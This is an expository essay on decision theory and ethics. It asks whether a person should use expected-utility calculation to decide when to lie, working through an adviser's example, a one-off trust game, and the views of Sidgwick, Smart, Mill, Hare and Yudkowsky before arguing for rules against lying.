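# Honesty and expected utility: whether to decide by calculation when to lie

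## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its orthodox form, expected utility theory, tells the agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. This rule applies to speech as well, because telling somebody something, true or false, is an act with possible results, just as buying insurance is. An agent who followed the theory strictly would therefore seem bound to lie whenever lying had the highest expected utility. Yet a person who calculates before each sentence whether to tell the truth is hardly what most of us mean by an honest person. The question is whether a decision to lie is like any other decision under uncertainty, or whether truthfulness needs a different treatment.

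Moral philosophers have long argued over a related question, whether one may ever lie. Augustine, Aquinas and Kant held that one may not, even to a would-be murderer, while Mill and Sidgwick held that one sometimes may. For someone who decides by calculation, small, safe, profitable lies are harder cases than a lie that saves a life, where calculation and common opinion agree. Suppose a client asks her adviser whether he has checked a figure in a report, and he has not. Saying "yes" saves him work worth 10, because if he says "no" he will have to do the check.

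### Lying, misleading, withholding, breaking a promise

In this report, a lie is an assertion the speaker believes is false, normally made so that the hearer will believe it. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is with his cousins, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery. The prisoner lied on the traditional definition, although what he said was true. The adviser would lie in the same way if he said "yes" without knowing that a colleague had run the check the night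 before.

The word "normally" is there because philosophers disagree about whether a liar must intend to be believed. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a student who denies cheating to a dean. The student does not intend the dean to believe him; he denies it because he knows the dean never punishes anyone who has not confessed. Carson counts the denial as a lie, but the traditional definition does not. This dispute does not affect the adviser's case, since he does want the client to believe him.

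Truthfulness is the practice of asserting only what one believes true, so a truthful person can still mislead others. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from two linguists, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Mary has been truthful but has tried to deceive John. The adviser could do the same by saying "We check every figure that goes to the regulator", if that is true but this figure is not going to the regulator.

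*On the Moral Distinction between Lying and Misleading* defends the view that the difference matters, starting from David Lewis's idea that conventions of truthfulness and trust fix what our words mean. Unlike the misleader, the liar breaks the convention of truthfulness and so takes unfair advantage of a practice everybody depends on. The distinction is harder to defend for someone who looks only at results. If the client ends up with the same false belief and the same loss, "yes" and the remark about the regulator may be equally bad, except that the remark gives the adviser a better excuse afterwards.

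The adviser would be withholding information if he sent the report and said nothing about checks. On the traditional definition this is not a lie, because he has made no statement, though silence can count as a statement when the parties understand it as one. A Californian court found a prospective juror, Eric Luis Meza, guilty of perjury after he responded to questions by sitting silent and keeping his hand down, which the court took to mean "no".

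Finally, the adviser might say "I will check it by Friday" and then not do it. If he meant it when he said it, he has broken a promise without telling a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises explains that they bind in an unusual way, because the promiser is obligated only to the person promised, and nobody has to make a promise. An assertion about a figure seems simpler, since it reports how things are.

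Still, both involve someone relying on another's word, and that reliance is what makes lying advantageous. Charles Fried argues that whoever asserts something implicitly promises the hearer that it is true, and asks her to believe it more on the strength of that assurance than on the evidence. A liar, on his account, makes and breaks the promise at the same moment. Carson describes assertion as a warrant, a guarantee that what one says is true, which invites others to rely on it. The point does not depend on every assertion being literally a promise. The client asks because she would rather take the adviser's word than check the figure herself, just as she might take his word that he will do it by Friday. In both cases she relies on his word instead of protecting herself in some other way, and he knows it. Where nobody offers or expects such reliance, it is doubtful whether there is a lie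 at all. Carson's example is a pair of hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their final price, each knowing that the other does the same.

### Expected utility, and whose utility it is

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols, for an act A with possible outcomes o,

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where P_A(o) is the probability of the outcome if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility, a number for how good the outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella means a dry but encumbered walk whatever the weather, with utility 5. Leaving it means getting wet (0) if it rains and walking dry and free (10) if it does not, so leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4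 × 10 = 4. The walker should take the umbrella.

The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the encumbered walk is worth 4, the wet one 2 and the free one 8, the walker ranks the three outcomes exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 4.4, against 4 for taking it. So when the adviser's saved work is "worth 10", the 10 measures how much better that outcome is, on a scale that lets him weigh it against the chance of losing a client and that need not be money.

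Nor need it be selfish. Expected utility theory is a theory of means: as Thoma describes the usual reading, it captures what it is to take the appropriate means to one's ends, whatever those ends may be. An egoist adviser enters only his own gains and losses. A utilitarian adviser enters everyone's well-being, and a benefit or harm to one person counts exactly as much as one of the same size to anybody else. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, works a sum of this impartial kind for an act with a 40 per cent chance of doing good worth 5 and a 60 per cent chance of doing harm worth 3. It comes to 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. The arithmetic is the egoist's arithmetic with different entries. (The utilitarian does take on one extra burden. He has to compare one person's gains with another's, and if utility only measures each person's preferences, there is no clear way to do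 it.)

A utilitarian adviser counts the client's losses, so he will avoid many of the lies an egoist would tell, but not all of them. If the figure is almost certainly right, and the hour he saves would go to another client who badly needs it, lying may have the higher expected utility even when everyone's interests count equally. The question of whether to decide by calculation when to lie therefore remains even if the adviser is unselfish.

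Critics of expected utility theory object to, among other things, how it treats risk and goods that are hard to compare. These objections would apply as much to deciding whether to carry an umbrella as to deciding whether to lie. Someone who finds the theory entirely convincing elsewhere still faces the puzzle about honesty.

### Criterion and decision procedure, act and policy

A criterion is what makes an act right or rational, while a decision procedure is the method an agent should use to choose. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the argument about lying depends on the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge by consequences, illustrates it with two comparisons. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not calculate forces before a shot. A good investment is one with a high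 total return, but an investor may do best to buy an index fund and not seek high returns. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that their utilitarian principle required people to calculate utility before every decision.

So the adviser can hold that expected utility determines which answer is right and still not consult it when a client asks him something. Hooker describes a moral decision procedure as a belief about how best to decide, together with a disposition, or settled tendency, to decide that way. He reports that virtually all consequentialists favour a procedure made up largely of familiar rules, including a rule against lying. They reject case-by-case calculation as an everyday method, where each statement, like any other act, is decided on separately by its expected utility. But they may reject it only as a method and keep expected utility as the criterion of what is right. In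 that case, if the adviser correctly calculates that a lie has higher expected utility than the truth, the lie is right by the criterion even though the rule forbids it.

One way to avoid that conflict is to assess a whole policy instead of a single act. A policy is a plan that fixes what an agent does in every situation of a given kind, and it is valued as a whole. "Answer every client truthfully" is a policy. So is "answer truthfully unless a lie would gain me more than 5", and so is case-by-case calculation. Suppose the adviser answers a hundred such questions a year. If he calculates separately for each answer, he treats what clients already expect of him as more or less fixed. If he calculates once for the whole policy, he includes its effect on what clients come to expect. The best policy may well include answers that he would reject if he judged each one separately.

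This differs from adopting a rule because one calculates badly. An adviser who follows the rule as a safeguard against his own errors still thinks that each answer should be judged by its own consequences, whereas one who thinks the policy is the proper thing to assess has changed the criterion. Rule-consequentialists make this change in ethics. In Hooker's formulation of their view, an act is permissible if the rules with the best consequences permit it. Whether a theory of rational choice can make the same change is much more contentious.

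### A one-off trust game

Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what other people choose, so the client now has a choice to make too. She first decides whether to rely on the adviser's word. If she does, he either tells her the truth and does the check, or lies. They deal with each other only once, nobody can punish a lie, and both know the payoffs, which represent each person's own interests.

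| What happens | Client gets | Adviser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Client does not rely on the adviser | 0 | 0 |
| Client relies, adviser tells the truth | 40 | 40 |
| Client relies, adviser lies | −20 | 50 |

The adviser gets 50 if he lies and 40 if he is honest, because the lie saves him 10 in work. The game has the same structure as one in Kreps (1990), *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, where a buyer chooses whether to trust a seller, and the seller chooses whether to honour or abuse that trust.

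The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which Turocy and von Stengel (2003) explain in *Game Theory*. One finds the best last move for the player who makes it, takes that move as given, and then does the same for the move before. Here the adviser moves last. Once the client has relied on him, he gets 40 if he is honest and 50 if he lies, so he lies. The client can foresee this. She would lose 20 by relying on him and get 0 by staying away, so she stays away. Both get 0, although both would have got 40 if she had relied on him and he had been honest.

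That result is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If only the client changed, and relied on the adviser, she would lose 20. If only the adviser changed, and told the truth, nothing would change because the client would still ignore him. It is not an equilibrium for the adviser to tell the truth and the client to rely on him, because he could then gain 10 by lying.

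If the client puts the chance of a truthful answer at p, relying on him is worth 40p − 20(1 − p) to her, which is above zero when p is greater than one third. She would therefore do business with him even if he lied to her somewhat more often than not. But if she can reproduce his reasoning and it always ends in a lie, p is zero and she will not rely on him.

If both columns measure well-being in the same units, a utilitarian adviser avoids this problem, because the truth brings 80 in total and the lie only 30. He faces another problem when outsiders have enough at stake. If the lie also brings 60 to people who are not party to the deal, its total rises to 90 and he tells it. A client who looks after her own interests and knows how he decides will then stay away again, so the 90 that justified the lie never comes about.

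Measured against what he could have had, the freedom to lie hurts the adviser as much as the client. He would be 40 better off if he could give up that freedom beforehand and she could see that he had. Repeated dealings may have that effect, and so may a policy that clients can predict. In a single meeting between strangers, saying "I will tell you the truth" does him no good, because she would have to take that statement on trust too.

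## The case for deciding each lie by its expected value

The client in the one-off game stayed away because she knew the adviser's payoffs and could follow his reasoning. Real clients seldom know so much. Suppose instead that the client has already decided to rely on the adviser and asks whether he has checked the figure. He has not, and his answer can't change what she expected of him when she asked. The case for calculation is that he should choose between saying yes and saying no by comparing their expected value, as he would with any two acts.

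### The adviser's sum

Saying "yes" saves him work worth 10. There is a 0.05 chance that the client discovers the lie, which would cost him 100 in lost business and embarrassment. He keeps the saved work either way. Measured against telling the truth, the lie is worth

10 − 0.05 × 100 = +5

so he should tell it. In general, a lie that gains g, and costs c if somebody discovers it, is worth telling when the probability of discovery is below g/c. Here that is 10/100, or 0.10. At exactly 0.10 he has no reason to prefer either answer, and at 0.12 the lie is worth −2. The cost of discovery matters just as much. If the probability stays at 0.05, discovery has to cost more than 200 before the truth comes out ahead.

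If discovery also meant doing the check after all, he would gain the 10 only when the lie went undiscovered. The lie would then be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, and the break-even probability of discovery would fall to about 0.09.

One time in twenty the client finds out, and the liar ends up 90 worse off than if he had been honest, but that does not make the decision to lie a mistake. In his half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams 1973), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart calls an act "rational" if it is likely, on the evidence the agent has, to produce the best results, and "right" if it actually does. Smart means results for everybody, but an egoist can use the same distinction. A lie that the client discovers may have been rational but wrong.

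### Why falsehood gets no penalty of its own

Someone who dislikes this answer could add a penalty for lying as such, and any penalty above 5 would make the adviser tell the truth. A defender of calculation will ask what the penalty represents. If it represents damage to the client or to the adviser's credibility, the sum should list that damage separately and at its actual size, which will be large for some lies and close to zero for others. Otherwise, the adviser is giving up 5 without preventing harm to anyone.

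(He may simply care about not lying, as some people care about not eating meat. Expected utility theory leaves his ends to him, so he can enter that too. But it gives no reason to an adviser who does not share the feeling.)

Torture always causes severe pain, so even someone who looks only at results has good reason for a standing presumption against it. But many times a month, people say "I'm fine" when they aren't, and usually nobody is hurt. So even though nobody thinks we should approach torture with an open mind, a presumption against lying that was anywhere near as strong would need some other support.

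### Sidgwick on the exceptions people already make

Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, discussed truth-speaking because people offered it as a striking example of a moral rule that does not rest on usefulness. He thought its exceptions suggested that it does. People hesitate to enforce the rule in just those cases where the truth seems to do no good, or where a particular harm outweighs the good. Deceiving someone who is trying to commit a crime seems legitimate, because he should not be able to rely on other people's word to carry it out. People hesitate to give a sick person bad news that may harm him. Politeness often requires us to suppress truths and suggest falsehoods, and Sidgwick noted that a respectable school of thinkers would even teach a religious truth through a historical fiction.

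He did not conclude that we should lie in these cases. Even one lie to a criminal harms the liar's habits and sets a bad example, so the case is doubtful on utilitarian principles. It is also doubtful by common sense, and this was part of his evidence, since the two agree on which cases are doubtful as well as in their verdicts. He thought the general habit of telling the truth was so useful that even strong reasons to lie in a particular case do not easily outweigh it.

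The agreement suggests that usefulness has something to do with the rule, but it does not show that usefulness fully explains the rule, because other explanations fit some of the same exceptions. Perhaps we may deceive the criminal because he has no right to our help. That explanation fits the invalid poorly, since he seems to have a better right than anyone to know about his own illness, though many people today would not accept that we may deceive him.

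A defender of calculation can also object to Sidgwick's caution. He weighs the reasons for a single lie against the value of a general habit of truthfulness, but a single lie does not destroy that habit. The calculation should instead include how much the lie would weaken the habit, which may be very little for an adult who has answered questions truthfully for decades.

### Smart on keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good

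About a century later, Smart defended act-utilitarianism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on how good or bad its total consequences are for everyone. He argues mostly from promises, but the argument applies equally to lies. Suppose someone keeps a generally useful rule although he knows that breaking it this time would do more good. He presumably adopted the rule because he cares about people's happiness, so it makes little sense to follow it at the expense of their happiness. Smart calls this "rule worship". The fact that keeping the rule is best in most cases doesn't justify keeping it in this one. Nor does the fact that a world where everybody tells the truth is better than one where nobody does, since some people can lie while others do not.

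A defender of rules might respond by adding exceptions to the rule. Smart takes up an argument by the philosopher David Lyons that this leads back to act-utilitarianism. Whenever breaking a rule would have the best results, that is evidence that the rule should contain an exception for such circumstances. "Do not lie" becomes "do not lie, except to murderers", then "or to spare a sick man pointless distress", and so on. No list of exceptions can cover every unforeseen case, so Smart suspects that an adequate set of rules would contain only one, "maximize probable benefit", which is the act-utilitarian principle. The argument assumes that learning, teaching and announcing exceptions has no drawbacks, which defenders of rules deny.

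Like the consequentialists Hooker describes, Smart relies on familiar rules in everyday cases, though he regards them as mere rules of thumb. His utilitarian jumps in to save a drowning man without asking whether the man is a dangerous criminal, and judges an act by its likely results only when he stops to deliberate. An adviser who worked this way would answer nearly all his clients' questions truthfully from habit, and would weigh the likely results of lying when he noticed that a lie might be worth telling.

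Some of Smart's examples involve saying what one does not believe. A sailor fighting on the right side of a just war captures an enemy submarine commander whose skill and courage have done nothing but harm. The sailor should still praise him, because this will encourage the sailor's own men to become as good at their work. If cannibals are about to boil a man, he may usefully tell them that the coming eclipse is a sign of the gods' displeasure. Smart relies on a distinction he takes from Sidgwick between the usefulness of an act and the usefulness of praising or blaming it.

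That distinction leads to an awkward result about acts done in secret. In a case Smart takes from Richard Brandt, the government in wartime England asks households to save fuel by heating their homes to no more than 50°F. A Frenchman living there reasons that almost everyone will comply, that his own heating will do no harm, and that he would be much more comfortable at 70°F. Smart accepts that the Frenchman ought to turn up the heat if he could keep it secret, and that people should condemn and punish him if they found out. By the same reasoning, the adviser could be right to lie even if his client would be right to blame him for it.

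Smart admits that common morality disagrees, but replies, "So much the worse for common sense ethics!" This is hard to combine with Sidgwick's argument, which offered agreement with common sense as evidence for the utilitarian account of truthfulness. A defender of calculation who dismisses common sense when it disagrees with him can hardly count its agreement as evidence.

### How far the indirect costs move the answer

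The adviser's first sum contained only his own gains and losses. A utilitarian adviser has to add the effects on everybody else, including the indirect ones. Sidgwick counted the effects of habit and example. Smart discusses a man who has informally promised to take the worse paid of two jobs and is tempted by the other, and he counts the loss of confidence that breaking the promise would cause. These effects are hard to measure, and the figures below are invented only to show how they enter the sum.

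| Entry | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Work saved | +10 | +10 |
| Cost to the adviser if discovered: 0.05 × 100 | −5 | +5 |
| The figure is wrong and the client loses by it: 0.02 × 100 | −2 | +3 |
| Habit, a greater chance that he later tells a harmful lie: 0.02 × 100 | −2 | +1 |
| Example, a colleague notices and copies him: 0.01 × 100 | −1 | 0 |
| Other clients trust advisers less if the lie becomes known: 0.05 × 40 | −2 | −2 |

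The lie now has negative expected value because the adviser gains too little from it. His own risk required a gain of more than 5, and the other losses have raised that figure to 12. If the check took longer and the lie saved him 20, the total would be +8 and he should tell it.

Some of these losses also depend on somebody finding out. If the adviser could be certain of secrecy, the second, fifth and sixth entries would disappear. He would be left with 10 − 2 − 2, or +6, which is more than he expected from the lie when he counted only himself. So the calculation favours the lies that are hardest to detect. Most people would not think a lie better for being hard to detect, and the client has particular reason not to, because she is the person least able to protect herself against it.

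Someone who decides each lie by its expected value need not lie often. Reducing Suffering's *Why Honesty Is a Good Policy*, an essay addressed to altruists, argues from consequences that outright lying to advance an altruistic cause is almost never wise, though it leaves more room for omitting facts. Among its reasons are credibility, the ability to make promises that others will accept, and protection against lie detectors and surveillance. An altruist who values these things enough will behave much as a strict moralist does, but his honesty depends on their value staying large in each new case. Two of the essay's other reasons, respect for common-sense heuristics and guarding against overconfidence, are reasons to distrust the calculation itself.

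### Lying by default when the sum favours it

In its plainest form, the position is that a person should lie whenever the calculation favours it, with no more hesitation than they would feel about any other act. The calculation should include the lost credibility, the chance of revenge by people whom the lie hurts, and any chance of prison, which is so bad that even a tiny probability of it can be enough to decide against lying. It should also include any damage to an arrangement in which people really do trust one another and keep faith, but the speaker should check that such an arrangement exists before giving up anything for its sake.

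Suppose bandits threaten to kill a traveller unless he hands over his gold. He empties his pockets, keeps the coins hidden in his sock, and says that they now have everything. If they believe him, he can give the coins to a charity that saves lives. Honour does not seem to require him to tell the truth here. The lie might still have a lower expected value than the truth, since a small chance that they search him and kill him for lying could outweigh the good the coins would do. But that would be a matter of prudence, and nobody would think less of him for having considered the lie.

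A job interview is a more ordinary example. An engineer is obsessed with the product he would be designing. He has learned from earlier interviews that when he says so, interviewers take him for a liar or a crank and turn him down. So he pretends to have a normal level of interest. He gets the job, and the company gets a good engineer. The interviewer may even end up with a more accurate idea of him than if he had told the truth.

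A quick talker might have found something true and charming to say, but most people cannot do that in the few seconds an interview allows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and holds himself to a far stricter standard, concedes in *Meta-Honesty* (2018) that a code of never saying anything false requires high verbal intelligence and unusually permissive company, because somebody who follows it cannot always answer "Fine" to "How are you?"

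The interview case may justify too much, however. If the engineer's lie is excused because it gives the interviewer a truer belief, then an applicant who is sure he is the best candidate could excuse a forged reference in the same way, and many applicants are sure of this. Someone who decides by expected value can answer that forgery is riskier and has worse consequences if discovered, which is true of most forgeries but not all.

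Under the same advice, misleading people with true statements, as the adviser did with his remark about the regulator, is no better than lying. If a shepherd boy shouts that there is a wolf by the sheep, and the villagers come running to find a drawing of a wolf, they have wasted as much time as if he had lied. Honest mistakes also count against a speaker, since his listeners care whether they do better by listening to him. A careful person who occasionally lies may be more worth listening to than a truthful person who is often wrong.

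The corresponding advice to hearers is to check whatever matters and is easy to check, and not to take people at their word just because they seem decent. The liar should not let his friends think he is unusually honest, and when it is safe he should explain to them the pressures that lead him and everyone else to lie.

This last piece of advice is attractive but fits badly with the rest. A friend who knows that he lies when he expects lying to do more good will discount what he tells her, including lies he might have good reason to tell. If he decided everything by expected value, he would sometimes do better to claim that he never lied. Either candour with friends is so beneficial that the calculation nearly always favours it, or he has exempted one kind of statement from the calculation.

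### Where the position is hardest to resist

Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Someone who decides by expected value would clearly lie, because saving a life matters far more than avoiding one more false sentence. An answer that is neither true nor false would not help. Yudkowsky considers a practice called Glomarization, in which a person says "I cannot confirm or deny that" whether or not there is anything to conceal, so that the reply reveals nothing. This fails when Nazis come to the door. He notes that an ordinary person of high honesty who was hiding fugitives would think it obligatory to lie. The same problem arises in less dramatic cases, such as when parents who would throw their teenage son out for being gay ask him whether he is. If he refuses to answer, they will draw their own conclusion.

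White lies support the case for nearly the opposite reason, because so little depends on them. If I tell a neighbour I like the colour she has painted her house when I don't, she is pleased, and she would not have repainted it on my advice. The benefit is small, but the lie does almost no harm.

In other cases the hearer does not expect the truth, as with Carson's two negotiators or players in a game that depends on deception. Hallquist (2014) wrote *White Lies* for people like a man he had met at a gathering, who announced before a game called Resistance that he had a policy of never lying, even in games like that. The policy did not clearly protect anyone. Hallquist added that he was not urging basically honest people with the normal view of white lies to stop being basically honest.

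These cases are strong evidence against an absolute ban on lying, but much weaker evidence for calculating each lie, because a person with a rule and a few exceptions would answer them the same way. Yudkowsky accepts the lie about the fugitives, but in *Meta-Honesty* he describes a default that needs a "crushingly heavy justification" for any departure, and an expected gain of 5 would hardly qualify.

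The two views disagree about the adviser's "yes". His client wants the truth, means to act on it, and has done nothing to forfeit it. To argue that the adviser may lie to her because we may lie to the murderer, a defender of calculation needs something like Smart's argument that the accepted exceptions to honesty have only their good results in common. But someone might think the exceptions share something else, for example that the hearer has no claim to the truth or is not relying on it. That person can accept every exception and still refuse to lie to the client.

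### What the sum takes for granted

The adviser's estimates have to be sound. He put the chance of discovery at 0.05, and if it is really a little over twice that, he should have told the truth. Some people object that nobody can put numbers on such things. Smart replies with the example of a man deciding whether to move his family to a tropical country, who considers how likely a change of government is and whether one of his children might catch an epidemic disease, and reaches a view without any numbers. Smart thinks that if we may do this in our own affairs, it is idle to say that we may not do it in ethics. He admits, though, that utilitarianism will have no secure theoretical basis until somebody provides an adequate theory of objective probability, and that ordinary prudence has none either. His reply shows that rough estimates are often all we have, but not that an adviser's estimates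 are reliable when he stands to gain from the lie. If the errors mostly favoured lying, that would be a reason to distrust the method.

The adviser also has to list every bad consequence of the lie, and he has no test for whether the list is complete. In the table above, the total fell below zero only at the last row. If he had stopped one row earlier, the total would have given him no reason against the lie, and if he had stopped two rows earlier, he would have told it.

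Finally, the client's trust must not depend on how the adviser decides whether to lie. The Frenchman's calculation gave the result it did because he assumed that very few people would reason as he did, a premise Smart states explicitly. The adviser needs a similar premise. His "yes" is worth 10 to him only because the client believes it, and she believes it because she assumes he would not do a calculation before answering. If she found out that he had, she would have reason to switch advisers, although this would not help her much if the others all decided in the same way.

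## The case for a rule because the calculation goes wrong

The adviser may misjudge the expected utility of lying, especially when a lie would suit him. A rule against lying would then protect him from these errors, and he could adopt it while keeping expected utility as his criterion.

In *What Utilitarianism Is*, chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, Mill grants that a lie would often help us over a momentary embarrassment or get us something immediately useful. But he thinks such a lie does more harm than good, because it makes us less sensitive about truthfulness and weakens the trustworthiness of what people say, which he calls "the principal support of all present social well-being". The adviser's longer table already had rows for habit and for other clients' trust, but they came to only 4, which Mill would presumably say is far too low.

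Mill also thought that people should not normally calculate at the moment of choice, so on his view the adviser should not simply correct the two figures and go on calculating. Sailors go to sea with the astronomical calculations already done in the Nautical Almanack, and Mill thought we should go through life with our minds similarly made up on common questions of right and wrong. He allowed much the same exceptions to truthfulness as Sidgwick, but he wanted their limits defined so that they would not spread.

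### Hare's two levels

The philosopher R. M. Hare gave this view its best-known form in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagines an archangel who knows everything relevant, thinks instantly and has no bias towards himself. He can decide every case by its consequences and needs no rules. At the other extreme is a "prole", whose human weaknesses are so severe that he can only follow simple principles he has picked up from others. Hare thinks all of us resemble both, to different degrees and at different times.

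We therefore need two kinds of thinking. In critical thinking, which we do best with time to spare and nothing to gain, we choose general principles by asking which would do most good if people accepted them. In intuitive thinking, we apply those principles without reopening the question, and we feel bad if we break them. We return to critical thinking when two principles conflict, or when a case differs greatly from those we chose the principles for. The adviser might settle on "do not lie to clients" on a quiet Sunday and follow it on Monday without reconsidering. If a murderer came to his door, his principle against lying would conflict with another about saving lives, and he could return to critical thinking.

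One person may find it hard to keep the two kinds of thinking apart. If the adviser knows that his reluctance to lie is only a device for producing good results, he may question it whenever a lie seems likely to produce better ones, which is when he needs it. Sidgwick considered dividing the two kinds of thinking between people instead. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, reads him as thinking that a utilitarian should probably not spread the doctrine too widely, because most people calculate badly and will do more good if they don't try. But this would mean that a few people keep the rest from knowing why they should be honest.

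Hare relies on upbringing instead. A reluctance someone has had since childhood does not disappear when he learns its purpose, and Smart is an example. He imagines promising a dying friend on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. Nobody else knows of the promise, and a hospital could do more good with the money. Smart argues that he ought to give it to the hospital, but says he is pretty sure he would keep the promise in practice.

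### Where the estimates go wrong

The most familiar error is to favour oneself. Smart, who defends calculation, describes an unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce. He will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he is more likely to reach the correct utilitarian answer by following common-sense morality than by calculating. The adviser is in a similar position because he wants to avoid the check and is also the one who puts the chance of discovery at 0.05 rather than 0.12.

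He may also miss harms to people who are not present. A colleague may sign the report because he thinks somebody has checked the figure, and the firm may have to answer for it later. Reducing Suffering makes a similar point about people who lie on behalf of a cause. A crime by an individual usually leads at worst to his own punishment, but the same crime by an advocate may discredit everyone who works for the cause.

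Many lies require further lies. When Smart imagines giving the money to the hospital, he notices that people will keep asking what the dying man made him promise, and that he will have to lie to each of them. In the adviser's case, the client may reply, "Good, which source did you use?" Suppose each lie he tells her has an independent 0.05 chance of being discovered. With one further lie, the chance that she catches him rises to 0.0975, just below the break-even figure of 0.10, and the original lie is worth only 0.25. With two further lies, the chance rises to about 0.14, and the original lie is worth about −4. He could confess instead of continuing to lie, but that would also do him some harm.

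Some losses are also too rare to show up in the adviser's experience. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ethical Injunctions*, calls some kinds of action black-swan bets, which occasionally go very badly wrong for reasons the person deciding had not considered. Suppose the adviser's lie has a 1 in 500 chance of leading to a lawsuit costing him 5,000. The expected loss of 10 turns his +5 into −5. Yet he would have a better than 80 per cent chance of telling a hundred such lies without being sued, and by then he might feel that he had tested his judgement thoroughly.

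Practice often corrects bad estimates, but it does a poor job of correcting estimates of the risk of lying. Someone who leaves his umbrella at home learns of his mistake the same afternoon if it rains. A client who suspects that her adviser has lied may say nothing, finish the project, and hire somebody else next year. The adviser thinks the lie worked and the client left for other reasons. If this happens often, his estimate of the danger will fall with experience when it ought to rise.

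A lie can also remove a check on the belief that led to it. Reducing Suffering considers a campaigner who is sure that some policy would reduce suffering and wants to misrepresent the arguments because he thinks the public is too biased to accept it. The public may be biased, or people may have noticed a problem that he hasn't. If he lies successfully, he loses his best chance of finding out which.

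None of this proves that everyone underestimates the bad consequences of lying. Someone with a strict upbringing may greatly overestimate how much a white lie will upset people, or how likely they are to notice it. Yudkowsky reports that people who want to revise their ethics always argue for more leniency, which would be odd if they erred equally in both directions. But this is his impression of people who came to him with arguments, and people who had privately become stricter would have had less reason to come.

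### What happens when the errors are fair

Even if the adviser's errors favour neither answer, he can still lose by acting on his estimates. Consider all the lies that tempt him in a year. Suppose their true net values, compared with telling the truth, average −5 with a standard deviation of 5. About two thirds of them are then worth between −10 and 0, and about one in six is really worth telling. His estimates add noise that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 5. (Both distributions are the usual bell curve.)

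Now he estimates a lie at +5. This may be a good lie that he has judged correctly, or a bad one that he has overrated, and there are many more bad ones to overrate. His best guess at its true value lies between the estimate and the average for such lies. How far it moves from the average towards the estimate depends on how much of the variation in his estimates is real:

best guess = −5 + w × (estimate + 5), where w = 25 / (25 + 25) = ½

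At an estimate of +5, this comes to −5 + ½ × 10 = 0. So a lie that looks as good as the adviser's first "yes" is worth nothing on average, and only lies with higher estimates are worth telling. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, w falls to 25/125, or 0.2, and the estimate has to exceed +20. With these averages, the threshold is 5 times the square of the ratio of the noise to the true spread, so doubling the noise quadruples the threshold.

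The next table gives the total value of three ways of handling a hundred tempting lies, compared with always telling the truth.

| What the adviser does | Noise of 5 | Noise of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tells every lie he estimates above 0 | −10 | −83 |
| Tells only lies above the corrected threshold | +13 | +1 |
| Never lies | 0 | 0 |

In the first row he loses even though his errors are unbiased, because he acts only on high estimates, which include his largest overestimates. With noise of 5, he lies in about 24 cases out of a hundred. If he corrects for the effect, he lies in about 8 and gains overall.

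Yudkowsky makes the same argument without the mathematics. His injunctions are rules against doing certain things even when they seem right, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception. He compares the exceptions to winning lottery tickets. Some tickets win, but this doesn't justify buying one, because you can't tell beforehand which will.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that tempting lies are bad on average. If their true values averaged 0, the threshold would be 0 however noisy his estimates were, and if they averaged more than 0, he should tell some lies that he estimates to be slightly harmful. So noise alone is no reason to be honest. Reducing Suffering raises the objection that lying is so common that it must benefit the people who do it. The essay replies that honesty works better in repeated dealings and among people who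 can easily check what they are told, but admits that this is not a complete answer. An egoist might reasonably think the average is positive for him. A utilitarian has a better case for a negative average, since he also counts the harm to the people who hear the lies.

### From a high threshold to a flat rule

The correction is itself an expected-utility calculation. An adviser who applies it ignores small estimated gains from lying but lies when the estimated gain is large enough, so the correction cannot by itself support a flat rule against lying. With noise of 5, an adviser who never lies loses 13 for every hundred temptations, compared with calculating properly, and he needs some further reason to accept that loss.

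One possible reason to follow a rule is that deliberating takes time and effort. In *Rule Rationality*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (2017) distinguishes two ways of being rational. An act-rational person chooses the best act in each situation. A rule-rational person chooses, for each kind of situation, a rule that is best on the whole or usually, though not necessarily always. In a lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Aumann gave the example of his fellow economist Reinhard Selten, who carried an umbrella even in the Negev desert in summer. Selten had adopted the rule in Germany, where the weather changes quickly, and could not be bothered to revise it for Israel. Aumann himself fastens his seat belt even to drive round the block at 10 km/h, because he could make the trip three times while he worked out whether it was long enough to need one.

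The time such a rule saves can be worth more than what calculation gains. The adviser's corrected calculation gains him 13 per hundred temptations, or 0.13 for each. If the check he wants to avoid would take an hour, and that hour is worth 10, then 0.13 is worth about 45 seconds of his time. An adviser who needs longer than that to think through each temptation would do better never to lie. With noise of 10, the limit falls to less than four seconds. This is a good reason to have a rule for everyday questions, but not for lies with very high stakes, where a mistake would matter far more than a few minutes of thought.

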